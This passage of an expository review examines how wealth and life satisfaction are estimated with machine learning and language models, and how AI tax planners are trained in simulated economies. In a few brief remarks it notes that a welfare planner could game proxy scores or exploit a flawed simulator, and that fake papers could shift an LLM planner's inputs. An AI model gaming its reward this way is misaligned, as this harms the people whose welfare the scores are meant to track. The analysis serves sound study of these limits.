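Labels go out of date as well. Zheng and colleagues compared wealth in censuses taken ten years apart. Using the old figures as predictions of the new ones gave an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, where assigning every place the new national average would have been more accurate than using its old score. New images help, and a small number of new labels helps more. Adding 5% of the later census to a model trained on older data restored most of its accuracy. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock found in *Moving targets*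 (2023), using survey data from six countries, that much simpler models that predict poverty from a short questionnaire also become less accurate as they age.

New survey data for training and testing these models may become harder to get. Many of the African studies rely on the DHS, which the US aid agency funded, and Sarmadi and colleagues describe the programme's abrupt shutdown. The shutdown makes prediction more attractive as a substitute for surveys, but it also removes the data needed to check whether the predictions still work.

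Sudden changes in welfare are the hardest to estimate. According to the World Bank's data blog, people's welfare can drop sharply in a crisis while their housing, education and possessions barely change. A model that uses only these inputs will miss the drop, and a more sophisticated algorithm can't recover information that the inputs lack. The same presumably applies to roofs and roads in satellite images, since a village can go hungry for months after food prices double before it looks any different from above.

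### What checking against surveys can show

A test on held-out survey data shows how closely a model reproduces the survey's measure in places like those surveyed. The results above are good enough to direct interviewers or to fill in a map between surveys. But the test can't detect errors that the survey and the model share. If interviewers never reach a group of people, or the asset index doesn't capture hunger, a model can score well while leaving out the same things.

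A model that compares places well may not be able to detect change within one of them. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) used phone-based models that predicted wealth and consumption well across Togo. But when they used phone data to measure the effects of cash transfers, the predictions did not reproduce the gains in food security and mental health that surveys had found. They think the changes were too small and recent, and the recipients too similar, for the effects to show up in phone records. A planner that used such predictions as its reward would have found little benefit from the transfers.

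Ndung'u and colleagues face the same difficulty in South Sudan. When they ran their model on newer images, the average score fell by 5.9 points between 2023 and 2025. This fits the known effects of the war in neighbouring Sudan, but they have no later survey to check the fall against and describe the figures as unvalidated.

Goodhart's law applies to these maps as well. The models predict wealth from roads, dense buildings and, in many cases, lights at night, so a planner rewarded for predicted wealth could raise a village's score by installing street lamps, even if its residents have no more to eat than before. Held-out tests would not reveal this problem, because none of the surveyed villages had lights installed to raise its predicted wealth.

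## Estimating life satisfaction and happiness with machine learning

A wealth map shows what people own, but not how they feel or what they think of their lives. To estimate both, researchers train models on people's answers to questions about their own wellbeing. How useful the models can be depends on how reliable those answers are and whether one person's 7 means the same as another's.

### What the surveys ask

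The most common question is some version of "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. Other questions ask about feelings, such as how often people smiled or felt angry. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* points out that these questions measure the emotions people remember, while prompts from a phone app come closer to measuring what they feel at the time. A hedonist would prefer the phone data, but most research on prediction uses life satisfaction.

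People do not always give the same answer when asked twice about their life satisfaction. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser et al., 2025) cites a correlation of 0.59 between the answers that the same people gave on two occasions. It treats each answer as a lasting state plus a random error from things like a passing mood. On this view, 59% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people, which is the most that even a perfect model could explain.

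This unreliability matters for rules that favour the worst off. Suppose the average answer is 7 and someone answers 2. With a correlation of 0.59 between repeated answers, that person's next answer will on average be about 4. Maximin applied to single answers would therefore partly select people whose answers were unusually low that day. Asking everyone twice and averaging the answers would raise the share of variation that reflects real differences between people to about 74%.

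### Whether people use the scale in the same way

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested whether people use rating scales differently by asking calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people rate the same thing differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences that were correlated with demographics. This correlation is worrying because habits shared by a group don't cancel out in its average the way individual quirks tend to.

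They model each person's scale use as a shift and a stretch, the same two distortions that changed which project was best when they affected Cara's figures. Suppose most people rate two calibration items 3 and 6, while Cara rates them 5 and 9. Her ratings are 4 points apart instead of 3, so her scale is stretched by a third and then shifted up by one point. If she rates her own life 9, the equivalent on other people's scale is (9 − 1) ÷ 4/3 = 6. The correction works only if Cara uses the scale in the same way for her own life as for the calibration items.

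Some people also simplify the scale by using only a few of its values, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that this is common and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does it. In surveys, education appears to add little or nothing to life satisfaction after adjusting for income, which has puzzled economists. Barrington-Leigh's explanation is that less educated people simplify more. Someone who would otherwise answer 8 may round up to 10, which hides some of the benefit of education. Studies that ignore this underestimate the benefit of income too.

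### Bond and Lang's critique of average happiness

Bond and Lang (2014) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that even if everyone used the scale identically, answers about happiness would reveal only an order. A person who answers 7 would be happier than one who answers 5, but the answers don't show that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

Suppose two people in one village both answer 5, and two people in another answer 2 and 7. The first village has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if happiness rises with the square of the answer, the averages become 25 and 26.5, and the second village is happier. Squaring keeps everyone in the same order, so if the answers only rank people by happiness, neither calculation is more correct.

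Researchers often try to get around this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and estimating the curve from the answers. Bond and Lang show that this can give odd results. In one example, 55% of both groups are "not too happy". In group A, 25% are "pretty happy" and 20% are "very happy", while in group B the figures are 30% and 15%. Group A looks happier, but its larger share at the top implies a wider curve. Since most people are in the bottom category, a wider curve also puts more people far below the cutoff for "pretty happy". Estimated average happiness is therefore lower in group A (−0.18) than in group B (−0.14).

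Bond and Lang prove that, if happiness in each group follows a bell curve, some relabelling of the scale can always reverse the ranking of two groups by average happiness unless the two curves have exactly the same spread, which almost never happens. Three well-known findings depend on the choice of curve: that an American programme made poor families happier by helping them move to better neighbourhoods, that women became less happy relative to men, and that the Easterlin paradox exists. The published version, Bond and Lang (2019), reverses the standard results in nine research areas.

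Bond and Lang note that the critique bears directly on social welfare functions, because relabelling the scale so that steps near the bottom count for more is the same calculation as applying a prioritarian function to the original answers. As with Harsanyi's utilities, a committee has to set the scale before choosing γ, and it cannot do this from the answers alone.

### Replies to the critique

One reply is to compare medians, because relabelling the scale never changes which group has the higher median. Researchers can then tell whether the typical person is happier in one country than in another, but this is of little use to a planner, since the median stays the same however miserable the bottom third become. Another proposal is to use response times, which contain some information about where people fall within each category because people tend to answer faster when their feelings are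 far from the border between two categories.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ask instead how unequal the steps would have to be to overturn published results, and whether people's steps are that unequal. They define

C = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. In a 2026 revision of the paper, 1,127 people in the US and UK answered a life-satisfaction question and then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The average C was about 0.17, and roughly 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. The researchers got a similar figure indirectly, by asking people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then give their actual height, which showed how many centimetres each step represented.

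Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. For about 60% of the estimates, some relabelling reverses the sign. If C is at most 0.20, the share falls to about 25%, and almost none of the main statistically significant results reverse. So findings such as "unemployment lowers life satisfaction" are fairly safe, but the relative sizes of effects are not. For example, the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varies a great deal even within the plausible range of C.

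This is a problem for a welfare function, which has to weigh one person's gain against another's. C is 0.17 if half of the ten steps are worth 0.5 points each and the other half 1.5. In a plain sum of the answers, moving one person from 8 to 10 counts twice as much as moving another from 3 to 4. But if the larger steps are all at the bottom of the scale, the first gain is worth 1 point and the second 1.5. However, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the unevenness varies from person to person without much pattern, so it should partly cancel out in large groups.

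### Predicting answers from survey data

Oparina and colleagues tested how well machine learning predicts life satisfaction from everything else in a survey. They used data from more than a million respondents in Germany, the UK and the US, and compared ordinary regression with several machine-learning methods. Gradient boosting did best. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The table shows the R² on people who were not in the training data.

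| Country | Usual variables: regression | Usual variables: gradient boosting | All variables: regression | All variables: gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| UK | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| US | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The usual variables include age, income, marital status, work and health. The full set has 67 variables in the US and about 450 in the other two countries. More data helped much more than a better algorithm. But some of the strongest predictors in the full British set were whether people worry a great deal or feel very relaxed, which comes close to asking them how they are. A government's administrative records would not contain these answers, so a planner relying on those records would probably get results nearer the left side of the table.

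An R² of 0.3 is about half the maximum that the reliability of the answers allows. A model with that R² has a typical error only about 16% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone. *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures using machine learning* reports a similar limit, with 37 predictors explaining 34% of the variation in students' life satisfaction and the best five alone explaining 31%.

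Predictions this weak shrink strongly towards the average, as they did in the wealth maps. With an R² of 0.3, their spread is only about 71% of the spread of people's lasting satisfaction. The spread of the raw survey answers is about 30% wider than that of lasting satisfaction, because the answers contain random error. An analyst measuring inequality in wellbeing would therefore get too high a figure from single survey answers and too low a figure from a model trained on them.

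### Reading a person's own words

People reveal things in writing that questionnaires don't cover. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) used GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to predict how about 10,000 American baseball fans had rated their day at the game from 0 to 10, using only their written comments. The predictions were within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time. The correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.82 for individual fans and 0.92 for daily averages.

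This is far better than the results from survey variables, but the task was much easier. The fans were rating one day out rather than their lives, and the survey had just asked them to explain the number they chose. Posts on social media or letters to a council would be less informative, and many people write neither.

The model's predictions were about one point too low on average, mostly because people who enjoyed themselves often wrote about what went wrong. A fan might give the day a 10 and then complain about parking. Hong and colleagues argue that people rate the experience as a whole but comment on whatever stood out, so the gap is not simply a mistake by the model. A city that estimated wellbeing from residents' complaints could mistake a contented neighbourhood with bad roads for an unhappy one.

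The predictions were 1.2 points too high for fans who gave the day 0 to 2. Some of this error is unavoidable, since predictions can't go below 0. But the model made the least happy fans look better off than they were and nearly everyone else look worse off. Running the model again would not have exposed the problem, because 87% of the predictions were identical across three runs.

### Giving a language model a profile

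A language model could in principle estimate life satisfaction without a wellbeing survey, using what it learned from text about the kinds of people who tend to be satisfied. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Four models predicted each person's life satisfaction from a short profile, which contained up to 46 of the person's answers to the World Values Survey on subjects such as income, health, religion and trust in government.

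| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 1.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.80 |

The fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, fell between 1.57 and 1.80. If the answers followed a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 1.8, so the worst model may have done no better than that. The regression had an advantage because it was trained on the life-satisfaction answers of other people in the same countries, while the language models were given none. For a country with no wellbeing survey, a fairer comparison would be a regression trained only on other countries.

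Pataranutaporn and colleagues also give the averages and spreads in a preprint. The true average was 7.01. GPT's was 6.93 and LLaMA's was 6.95, so a utilitarian who needed only the total would have been well served by either. But the standard deviation of the models' predictions was between 1.07 and 1.36, compared with 2.28 for the real answers. Every method, including regression, made its largest errors for people at the ends of the scale, especially those who answered 4 or less, and the language models did this most. (The survey's scale starts at 1, but the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 10. That probably adds to some of the errors, but it cannot explain why predictions for the least satisfied were too high, since a scale that starts lower should produce lower numbers.)

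The models also underestimated differences between countries. After adjusting for people's circumstances, life satisfaction in the real data ranged from 2.1 points below the US to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions were mostly within half a point of the US. They failed to predict the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and predicted that people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe would be only slightly less satisfied than average. Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which contribute less of the text that models learn from.

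Compared with the survey, the models underweighted income and people's sense of freedom over their lives, and overweighted unemployment and poor health. In the survey, extra income goes with a larger rise in satisfaction in less developed countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted nearly the same rise in both. A planner using them would therefore underestimate the benefit of sending money to poor countries.

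The models also gave education more weight than it had in the survey, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues count as an error. If Barrington-Leigh is right that surveys understate the benefit of education, part of the difference may be due to error in the survey.

### The experiment with invented facts

To find out how the models make their predictions, Pataranutaporn and colleagues wrote fake research papers about things that cannot affect anybody's life. In one set, people who listen to unicorn voices were more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. The researchers gave the models these papers and had them predict satisfaction for profiles that mentioned one of these things, or one of five others in between, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet, which the papers did not cover.

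For GPT, Gemma and LLaMA, predicted satisfaction changed smoothly from one end of the list to the other, in line with how similar the phrases were. When the researchers swapped which end was good, the slope reversed. Papers on unrelated topics produced no slope. Claude's predictions changed in the same direction, but too weakly to be statistically distinguishable from the control group's results.

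Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on associations between words rather than an understanding of the concepts. The experiment shows that similar wording can move a prediction, but a person who had read those papers and nothing else about dragons might also guess that a dragon is more like a dinosaur than a unicorn's voice. More practically, a few fake papers were enough to change the estimates, so anyone who could give documents to a welfare planner could change its welfare inputs in the same way.

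The researchers also tried to correct one of the errors. Claude had rated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe as equal to or higher than in the US, after adjusting for circumstances. When the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is usually lower than in most other regions, its predictions for the four countries fell and became more accurate, though some error remained. Predictions for Latin America and other places also changed, although the researchers hadn't mentioned those places. The planner therefore needs to test this kind of correction everywhere it will use the model, which requires survey data from all of those places.

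### Whether newer models would do better

The four models came out between July 2024 and March 2025, and none was the largest its developer offered. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the exact errors are out of date. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, report much better results on a related task. They asked four models to predict how willing people in 125 countries think others are to contribute money to climate action, and the models, particularly Claude, were accurate. But the models were predicting national averages, which is easier than predicting one person's answer, so these results do not show that newer models can accurately predict individual answers.

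A better model could probably correct the weights on income and education, and learn that Mexicans are more satisfied than their incomes would predict. But it could not recover information missing from the profiles, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that surveys rarely record events such as a divorce or a bereavement. A regression trained on the same profiles, with about 51,000 people's answers, still had an average error of 1.37 points, and Oparina and colleagues' results suggest that more flexible methods would reduce this only slightly. The largest improvements will probably require asking people more questions, and a survey that does this could ask them directly how satisfied they are.

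### Why errors among the least satisfied matter most

Suppose one person's life satisfaction is 2 and another's is 8, and a model predicts 5 and 7. The total rises only from 10 to 12, but the first person loses most of their priority, as the poorest household did in the wealth example. If a planner treats 0 as a true zero and uses γ = 2, a small gain should count 16 times as much for the first person as for the second, but using the predicted scores, it counts only about twice as much.

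Maximin can prioritise the wrong person. If the model predicts 6 for someone whose true score is 2, and 5.5 for someone whose true score is 5, maximin will prioritise the second person because they appear to be the worst off.

Many people would want a planner to favour the worst off. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) asked people to choose between gambles over lives at different levels of satisfaction, and found an aversion to inequality that did not depend on their politics. A planner whose social welfare function favours the worst off could still use predictions to decide where to send interviewers, as the SAFE method does for poverty, and then base its decisions on people's answers.

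### Scoring scenarios

Other models estimate how pleasant a situation is, but not for any particular person. These include the text model in Hendrycks's textbook that gave −4.6 for pulling the lever in the train example and −7.9 for leaving it alone. The textbook also describes a model trained on video clips. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) instructed online workers to watch pairs of videos and say which one they thought other workers would find more pleasant, and whether the difference was slight or strong. A model trained on such answers learns what raters expect other raters to enjoy watching, which is not a close measure of the wellbeing of the people in the videos.

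Comparisons also affect what the scores mean. Models that learn from them commonly use this formula, where W is the score:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(W(B) − W(A)))

If the textbook's scores come from a formula like this, the gap of 3.3 between pulling the lever and leaving it alone means that about 96% of raters would prefer the scene where someone pulls it. The gap measures how much people agree, not how much wellbeing is at stake. Nearly everyone would prefer a warm bath to a cold one, so that pair could have the same gap. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so zero has no special meaning.

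A planner could not add these scores up to get total wellbeing. In the textbook's examples, touching a coin to the prongs of a charger scores −6, which is worse than the −4.6 for sending a train into one person. This ranking may be reasonable as a measure of how unpleasant each would be for the narrator, but it is absurd as a measure of total wellbeing.

The models also score individual moments, but most policies affect whole lives. Hendrycks cites an estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking three-second moments. A general wellbeing function would need a way to weigh an unpleasant evening of study against the better job it leads to, and ratings of short scenes contain no information about this trade-off.

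### Predicting an answer and predicting the effect of a policy

A planner needs to know how its actions would change people's wellbeing. All the tests above measure only whether a model can predict answers that people have already given, which is easier. A model can do that well without distinguishing causes from correlations. For example, people who have recently seen a doctor probably report lower satisfaction on average, so a recent visit would help to predict a low score. A planner that treated this correlation as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that closing clinics would raise satisfaction.

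Oparina and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. In the British data, predicted life satisfaction stops rising at a household income of about £40,000, adjusted for household size. This result compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that taxing income above that level wouldn't reduce anyone's life satisfaction. Someone whose income fell from £80,000 to £60,000 might become less satisfied if they could no longer pay the mortgage.

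Adjusting for more variables can make this problem worse. Education may raise life satisfaction partly by leading to better-paid work and better health. A regression that holds income and health constant excludes those benefits and estimates only the remaining effect, which may be close to zero. This estimate can be useful for predicting someone's life satisfaction when their income is known, but a government deciding whether to build a school should count those benefits too.

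Estimating a policy's effects takes a different kind of evidence, ideally an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the policy first. Researchers can then compare the two groups' answers and use machine learning to find who benefits most. Such evidence is scarce. Only about 4% of the estimates that Kaiser and Lepinteur collected came from randomised trials, natural experiments or policy reforms, though these were less likely than others to change sign when the scale was relabelled.

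Random assignment also helps with differences in scale use, because generous and strict raters end up in both groups in similar numbers. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that researchers can learn about causal effects even when people use the scale differently, as long as scale use is unrelated to the treatment. That condition can fail if the policy changes how people answer. An education programme might make its students more satisfied and also teach them to use the whole scale, so some who would have rounded up to 10 now say 8. Their average score could then fall even though their lives had improved.

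## AI planners in simulated economies and laboratory groups

An AI planner needs data on how people would respond to a policy, but few experiments provide it. Governments almost never randomise income tax, and a planner that learns by trial and error may need millions of attempts. Researchers have therefore trained planners in simulated economies where the workers are also AI agents, and have tested a few of the resulting rules on small groups of paid volunteers.

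### The AI Economist

The founding case is *The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) (a different Zheng from the one who mapped wealth in Africa). In its main simulation, four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade with each other, and build houses from one unit of each material. Each house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. An episode lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the AI planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner has data on what each worker owns and trades, but not on how skilled they are.

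Both the workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning. A worker's utility depends on the coins C it has after tax and on the labour L it has done so far:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Its reward at each step is the change in u. Setting η at 0.23 makes extra coins add less to a richer worker's utility. Ten more coins add 5.4 to the utility of a worker who has 10 coins and 3.4 to that of a worker who has 100.

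The planner's reward at each step is the change in social welfare W, for which Zheng and colleagues tried two definitions. The first, which they call utilitarian, is a weighted average of the workers' utilities:

W = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ωₙuₙ

Each weight ωᵢ is proportional to 1/Cᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The second multiplies equality by productivity:

W = (1 − G × n/(n − 1)) × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

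G is the Gini coefficient of the workers' coins. The first factor is 1 when all workers have the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything.

Training the planner and the workers together is unstable, because a new tax schedule changes which behaviour benefits the workers most, and their new behaviour changes which schedule is best. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by training in two phases. In the first, the workers trained without taxes while the penalty for labour rose gradually from a low level. Most actions take effort and few earn anything, so a beginner facing the full penalty tends to learn to do nothing. The second phase, which lasted a billion steps, introduced taxes and raised the cap on rates from 10% to 100%. At first the planner received a large bonus for randomness and so set rates more or less at random, which taught the workers to respond to almost any schedule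 before the planner began to optimise.

### What the two functions reward

Neither function is the utilitarian sum. Weights of 1/C favour the poor, which a prioritarian might welcome, but here the weights also change with the outcome. If two workers have 10 and 100 coins, W is 9.7, ignoring labour. If the richer worker's coins rise to 1,000 and the poorer worker still has 10, W falls to 8.9, because the richer worker's high utility now has a much smaller weight. The function therefore violates strong Pareto. A sum of logarithms also gives a small gain a weight of 1/C, but it satisfies strong Pareto.

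Equality times productivity is calculated from coins alone and ignores labour, so it is not a function of wellbeing. It is close to Sen's Gini-adjusted average, but applied to coins. The score would rise if every worker worked twice as hard for one more coin each. With four workers, the formula is a weighted sum of coins in which the poorest worker's coins count 2 each, the next worker's 1⅓, the third's ⅔ and the richest worker's 0, so the richest worker can raise the score only through taxes and trade that bring coins to the others.

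### Results against Saez's formula

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with no taxes, with a version of the US federal schedule, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Saez's formula gives the tax rate on an extra coin at each level of income:

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

In this formula, g is the average welfare weight of the people who earn more than that level, compared with a population average of 1. The term a is larger when many people earn about that much and few earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin, and a higher e makes the best tax rate lower.

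The first test was a one-step economy that meets the formula's assumptions. Each of 100 workers chose once how much to work, and nobody's choice affected anyone else's best choice. The planner learned almost the same tax schedule as the formula gives, and the two schedules produced statistically indistinguishable welfare. This shows that the training method can find a known optimum, which is a necessary but fairly easy check.

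In the building economy with four workers, the planner beat Saez's formula by 8% on weighted utility and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The utility percentages depend on where the utility scale has its zero, so they need careful interpretation.

The formula did worse in this economy because it treats workers as independent. When the planner raised the tax on incomes of 204 to 510 coins, which only the most skilled builder earned, that builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who lived by gathering and selling. An ordinary regression on the simulated data put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare when Zheng and colleagues set the elasticity to about 3. With g = 0.4 and a = 2, the first value gives a tax rate of 26% and the second gives 9%.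 They used the best value for the formula, which makes the comparison fairer. But as they acknowledge in the earlier version of the work, the formula's welfare weights do not quite match the planner's objective, so some of the planner's lead may come from that difference.

The workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that. A worker who earns 100 coins every year pays 100 in tax over two years, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. High earners in the simulation discovered this by themselves and alternated between high-income and low-income years whenever tax rates fell at higher incomes. They did not do this under the US schedule, where rates only rise with income. The planner kept its lead despite the avoidance because it had trained against workers who were free to try it.

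### How the chosen function changed the taxes

The learned tax schedules differ from any in use. With four workers, the highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest rates fell on the incomes just below and above that range. The two welfare functions gave similar taxes with four workers. With ten, the taxes differed more, and overall rates were lower when the planner maximised equality times productivity. The choice of function also affected how the other schedules ranked. Saez's formula always beat the US schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

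Geography mattered about as much as the objective. In some versions of the world, an impassable river separated a side with both materials from a side with only stone. When the planner maximised equality times productivity and the two most skilled workers lived on the side with both materials, incomes of 204 to 510 coins faced lower rates than the lowest incomes did. When those two lived on the side with only stone, the order reversed. Zheng and colleagues write that nobody can give an intuitive explanation of these schedules, and they take the differences as evidence that the planner adapts. A government would have trouble defending a tax that nobody can explain intuitively. A schedule learned in one economy may also be wrong for another that differs only in who lives where.

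### The test with online workers

In the first version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tested a learned tax schedule on US participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Groups of four played a five-minute building game under each of the four tax systems in random order. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that grew with their utility in the game, so effort in the game cost them real money.

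The researchers had to simplify the economy. They removed trade because none of the trading screens they tried was usable enough, though the top tax rate had affected the poorest workers through trade. Only building counted as labour. People earned much less than the AI workers had, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. They also used one fixed tax schedule instead of a planner that responds each year. They picked it from several that had done well in simulation, after finding that planners with more random behaviour transferred poorly.

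On equality times productivity, the learned schedule scored about the same as Saez's formula and clearly better than no taxes. On utility weighted by inverse income, it scored higher than all three alternatives. The first result comes from 51 games and the second from a separate batch of 60. The researchers had dropped another 14 games in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total, mostly to remove players who had lost their connection or stood still. But tax rates can also cause low output, so this rule could have excluded some of the worst games under a schedule that discouraged work.

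Human players walled each other off from the wood and stone, and sometimes trapped a rival in a corner, which the AI workers never learned to do. The tax schedule still did well, which is encouraging. But the test left out trade, so it can't show whether the planner correctly accounted for the interactions that had given it its advantage over Saez.

### Does the planner need to watch the economy?

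The AI Economist observes prices, trades and everyone's possessions before it sets taxes. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced all of these observations with a fixed row of ones and retrained the planner, and its performance did not change. They ran the experiment only three times, but the result suggests that the planner had found a good constant tax schedule and that any response to economic conditions added nothing.

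They then compared planners in three games where players who each pursue their own interest do badly as a group, such as harvesting from a shared resource. In two of them, a very simple method matched or beat the AI Economist. The simple method mostly repeats the best policy found so far and occasionally tries another at random. A language model needed even fewer trials. The researchers gave it a description of the game and a list of past policies with their results, and asked it for the next policy to try.

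*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a similar case in central banking. In a comparison of nine learning methods on a simulated interest-rate problem fitted to US data, one of the simplest performed best. If simple methods work this well, the difficult part of building a welfare planner is probably simulating the people.

### Workers and planners made from language models

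Workers in the AI Economist differ only in their skill, their starting place and what they own. Language models allow researchers to give each worker a biography. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to incomes from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large official survey of US households, and draws each worker's skill from that curve. A language model then writes personas from population statistics. One is a 32-year-old who runs a technology start-up, works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more tax. Each of 100 such workers reads about its recent income and taxes and replies with the number of hours it will work.

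The planner is a language model too. It reads a summary of incomes and past results, including the best schedule so far, and proposes changes to the rates. Its score is

W = u₁/z₁ + u₂/z₂ + … + uₙ/zₙ

where zᵢ is a worker's income before tax. These weights do not add up to 1, which makes the odd effect of the AI Economist's weights worse. If a worker halves their hours, z halves, and the worker then adds more to W as long as their utility falls by less than half. A planner could therefore raise its score by discouraging work, even if everyone ended up with less utility.

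In one version, workers also lose utility when the language model judges that their persona would be unhappy with the tax policy. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a single tax bracket that doesn't match the persona's wishes halves the worker's utility. It is debatable whether a political opinion should count as wellbeing, and here a language model made up the characters who hold the opinions.

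According to the abstract, the planner improves on Saez's solutions, but in the experiments the Saez schedules did better. With the seven US brackets, the planner's schedule raised W by 93% over current US rates, and a schedule found by Saez-style rate adjustments raised it by 114%. A Saez schedule also did better in a simpler economy with three brackets. The search for the Saez schedules started from the planner's solution, which gave them some advantage. Most of these runs used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 90% of the best known welfare. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 98%. A current model could hardly do much better on this problem, so stronger planners will not make the results more informative about real taxes.

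*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over ten years. One household is a 58-year-old newspaper deliverer in San Antonio who expects to earn $567 this month and has $13,072 in savings. Each month, the model simulating him receives information on prices, interest and tax rates, and returns his willingness to work and the share of his money he will spend, each as a number between 0 and 1.

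The planner in this study has no welfare function. The researchers give it incomes, wealth, past tax rates and past scores for equality and productivity, then ask for the tax rates that would build the society it considers best. They judged the outcome by equality times productivity, and the planner scored highest on this measure in the later years, but they never told it to maximise that product. Whatever trade-off it made came from its training, and a user who disagreed would have no parameter to change. The comparison with Saez is also doubtful, because the formula printed in the appendix raises the tax rate when people respond more strongly to taxes, when it should lower it. If Wang and colleagues ran it as printed, their planner outperformed an incorrect version of Saez's formula.

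*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the AI Economist's simulated economy but improves the planner. The new planner infers workers' hidden traits, such as skill, from their behaviour, and trains on its own predictions of what they will do. With four workers, it achieved more equality than a standard reinforcement-learning planner at about the same productivity. The paper does not compare it with Saez's formula. The planner's tax brackets apply to everyone alike, but a planner that can infer skill could in principle tax people on what they are able to earn rather than what they do earn. Zheng and colleagues expected that using richer data to set individual taxes would need a robust debate.

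### How simulated behaviour compares with real behaviour

Karten and colleagues checked their simulated incomes against the survey and found a very good fit, but incomes were an input to the simulation. A tax planner needs to know how much less a real teacher or entrepreneur would work if the tax rate rose by ten percentage points, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues compared their simulated workers' responses with data on real workers. The personas are also only partly realistic, because Karten and colleagues drew age, occupation and other traits separately, ignoring the links between them.

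The simulations also differ in how taxes affect productivity. In the AI Economist, total output is always highest without taxes, because taxes discourage work. In TaxAgent, the untaxed economy has the lowest productivity (which Wang and colleagues measure by average wealth) and more than 10% unemployment, against 2% to 5% under the tax systems. The AI Economist's workers learned from rewards, while TaxAgent's are language models playing parts. Planners trained in the two simulations would learn opposite lessons about the economic cost of redistribution, and neither simulation can show which is closer to the truth.

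Larger simulations have not removed the problem. Rawat reviews TaxAI, a simulated economy that its developers calibrated to US data and scaled to 10,000 households, and a 2025 planner that set taxes in it for 1,000 households. Output per person under the planner's taxes was four times that under Saez's formula and nineteen times that under the actual 2022 US schedule. No plausible change in income tax would multiply US output by nineteen. A gain that large is better evidence of a fault in the simulated economy, or of a planner exploiting one, than of a better tax. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because the planner optimised for a simulator that is a proxy for the real economy.

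The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, warns that patterns in past data break down once a policy changes, because people adapt to the new policy. Zheng and colleagues argue that their approach escapes this problem because their simulated workers adapt too. That is true within the simulation, but the workers can adapt only in ways it allows. They can shift income between years, but they can't emigrate, hire an accountant or vote the planner out. Rawat calls the welfare results "suggestive rather than decisive" for this reason and because the ranking depends on the welfare function used.

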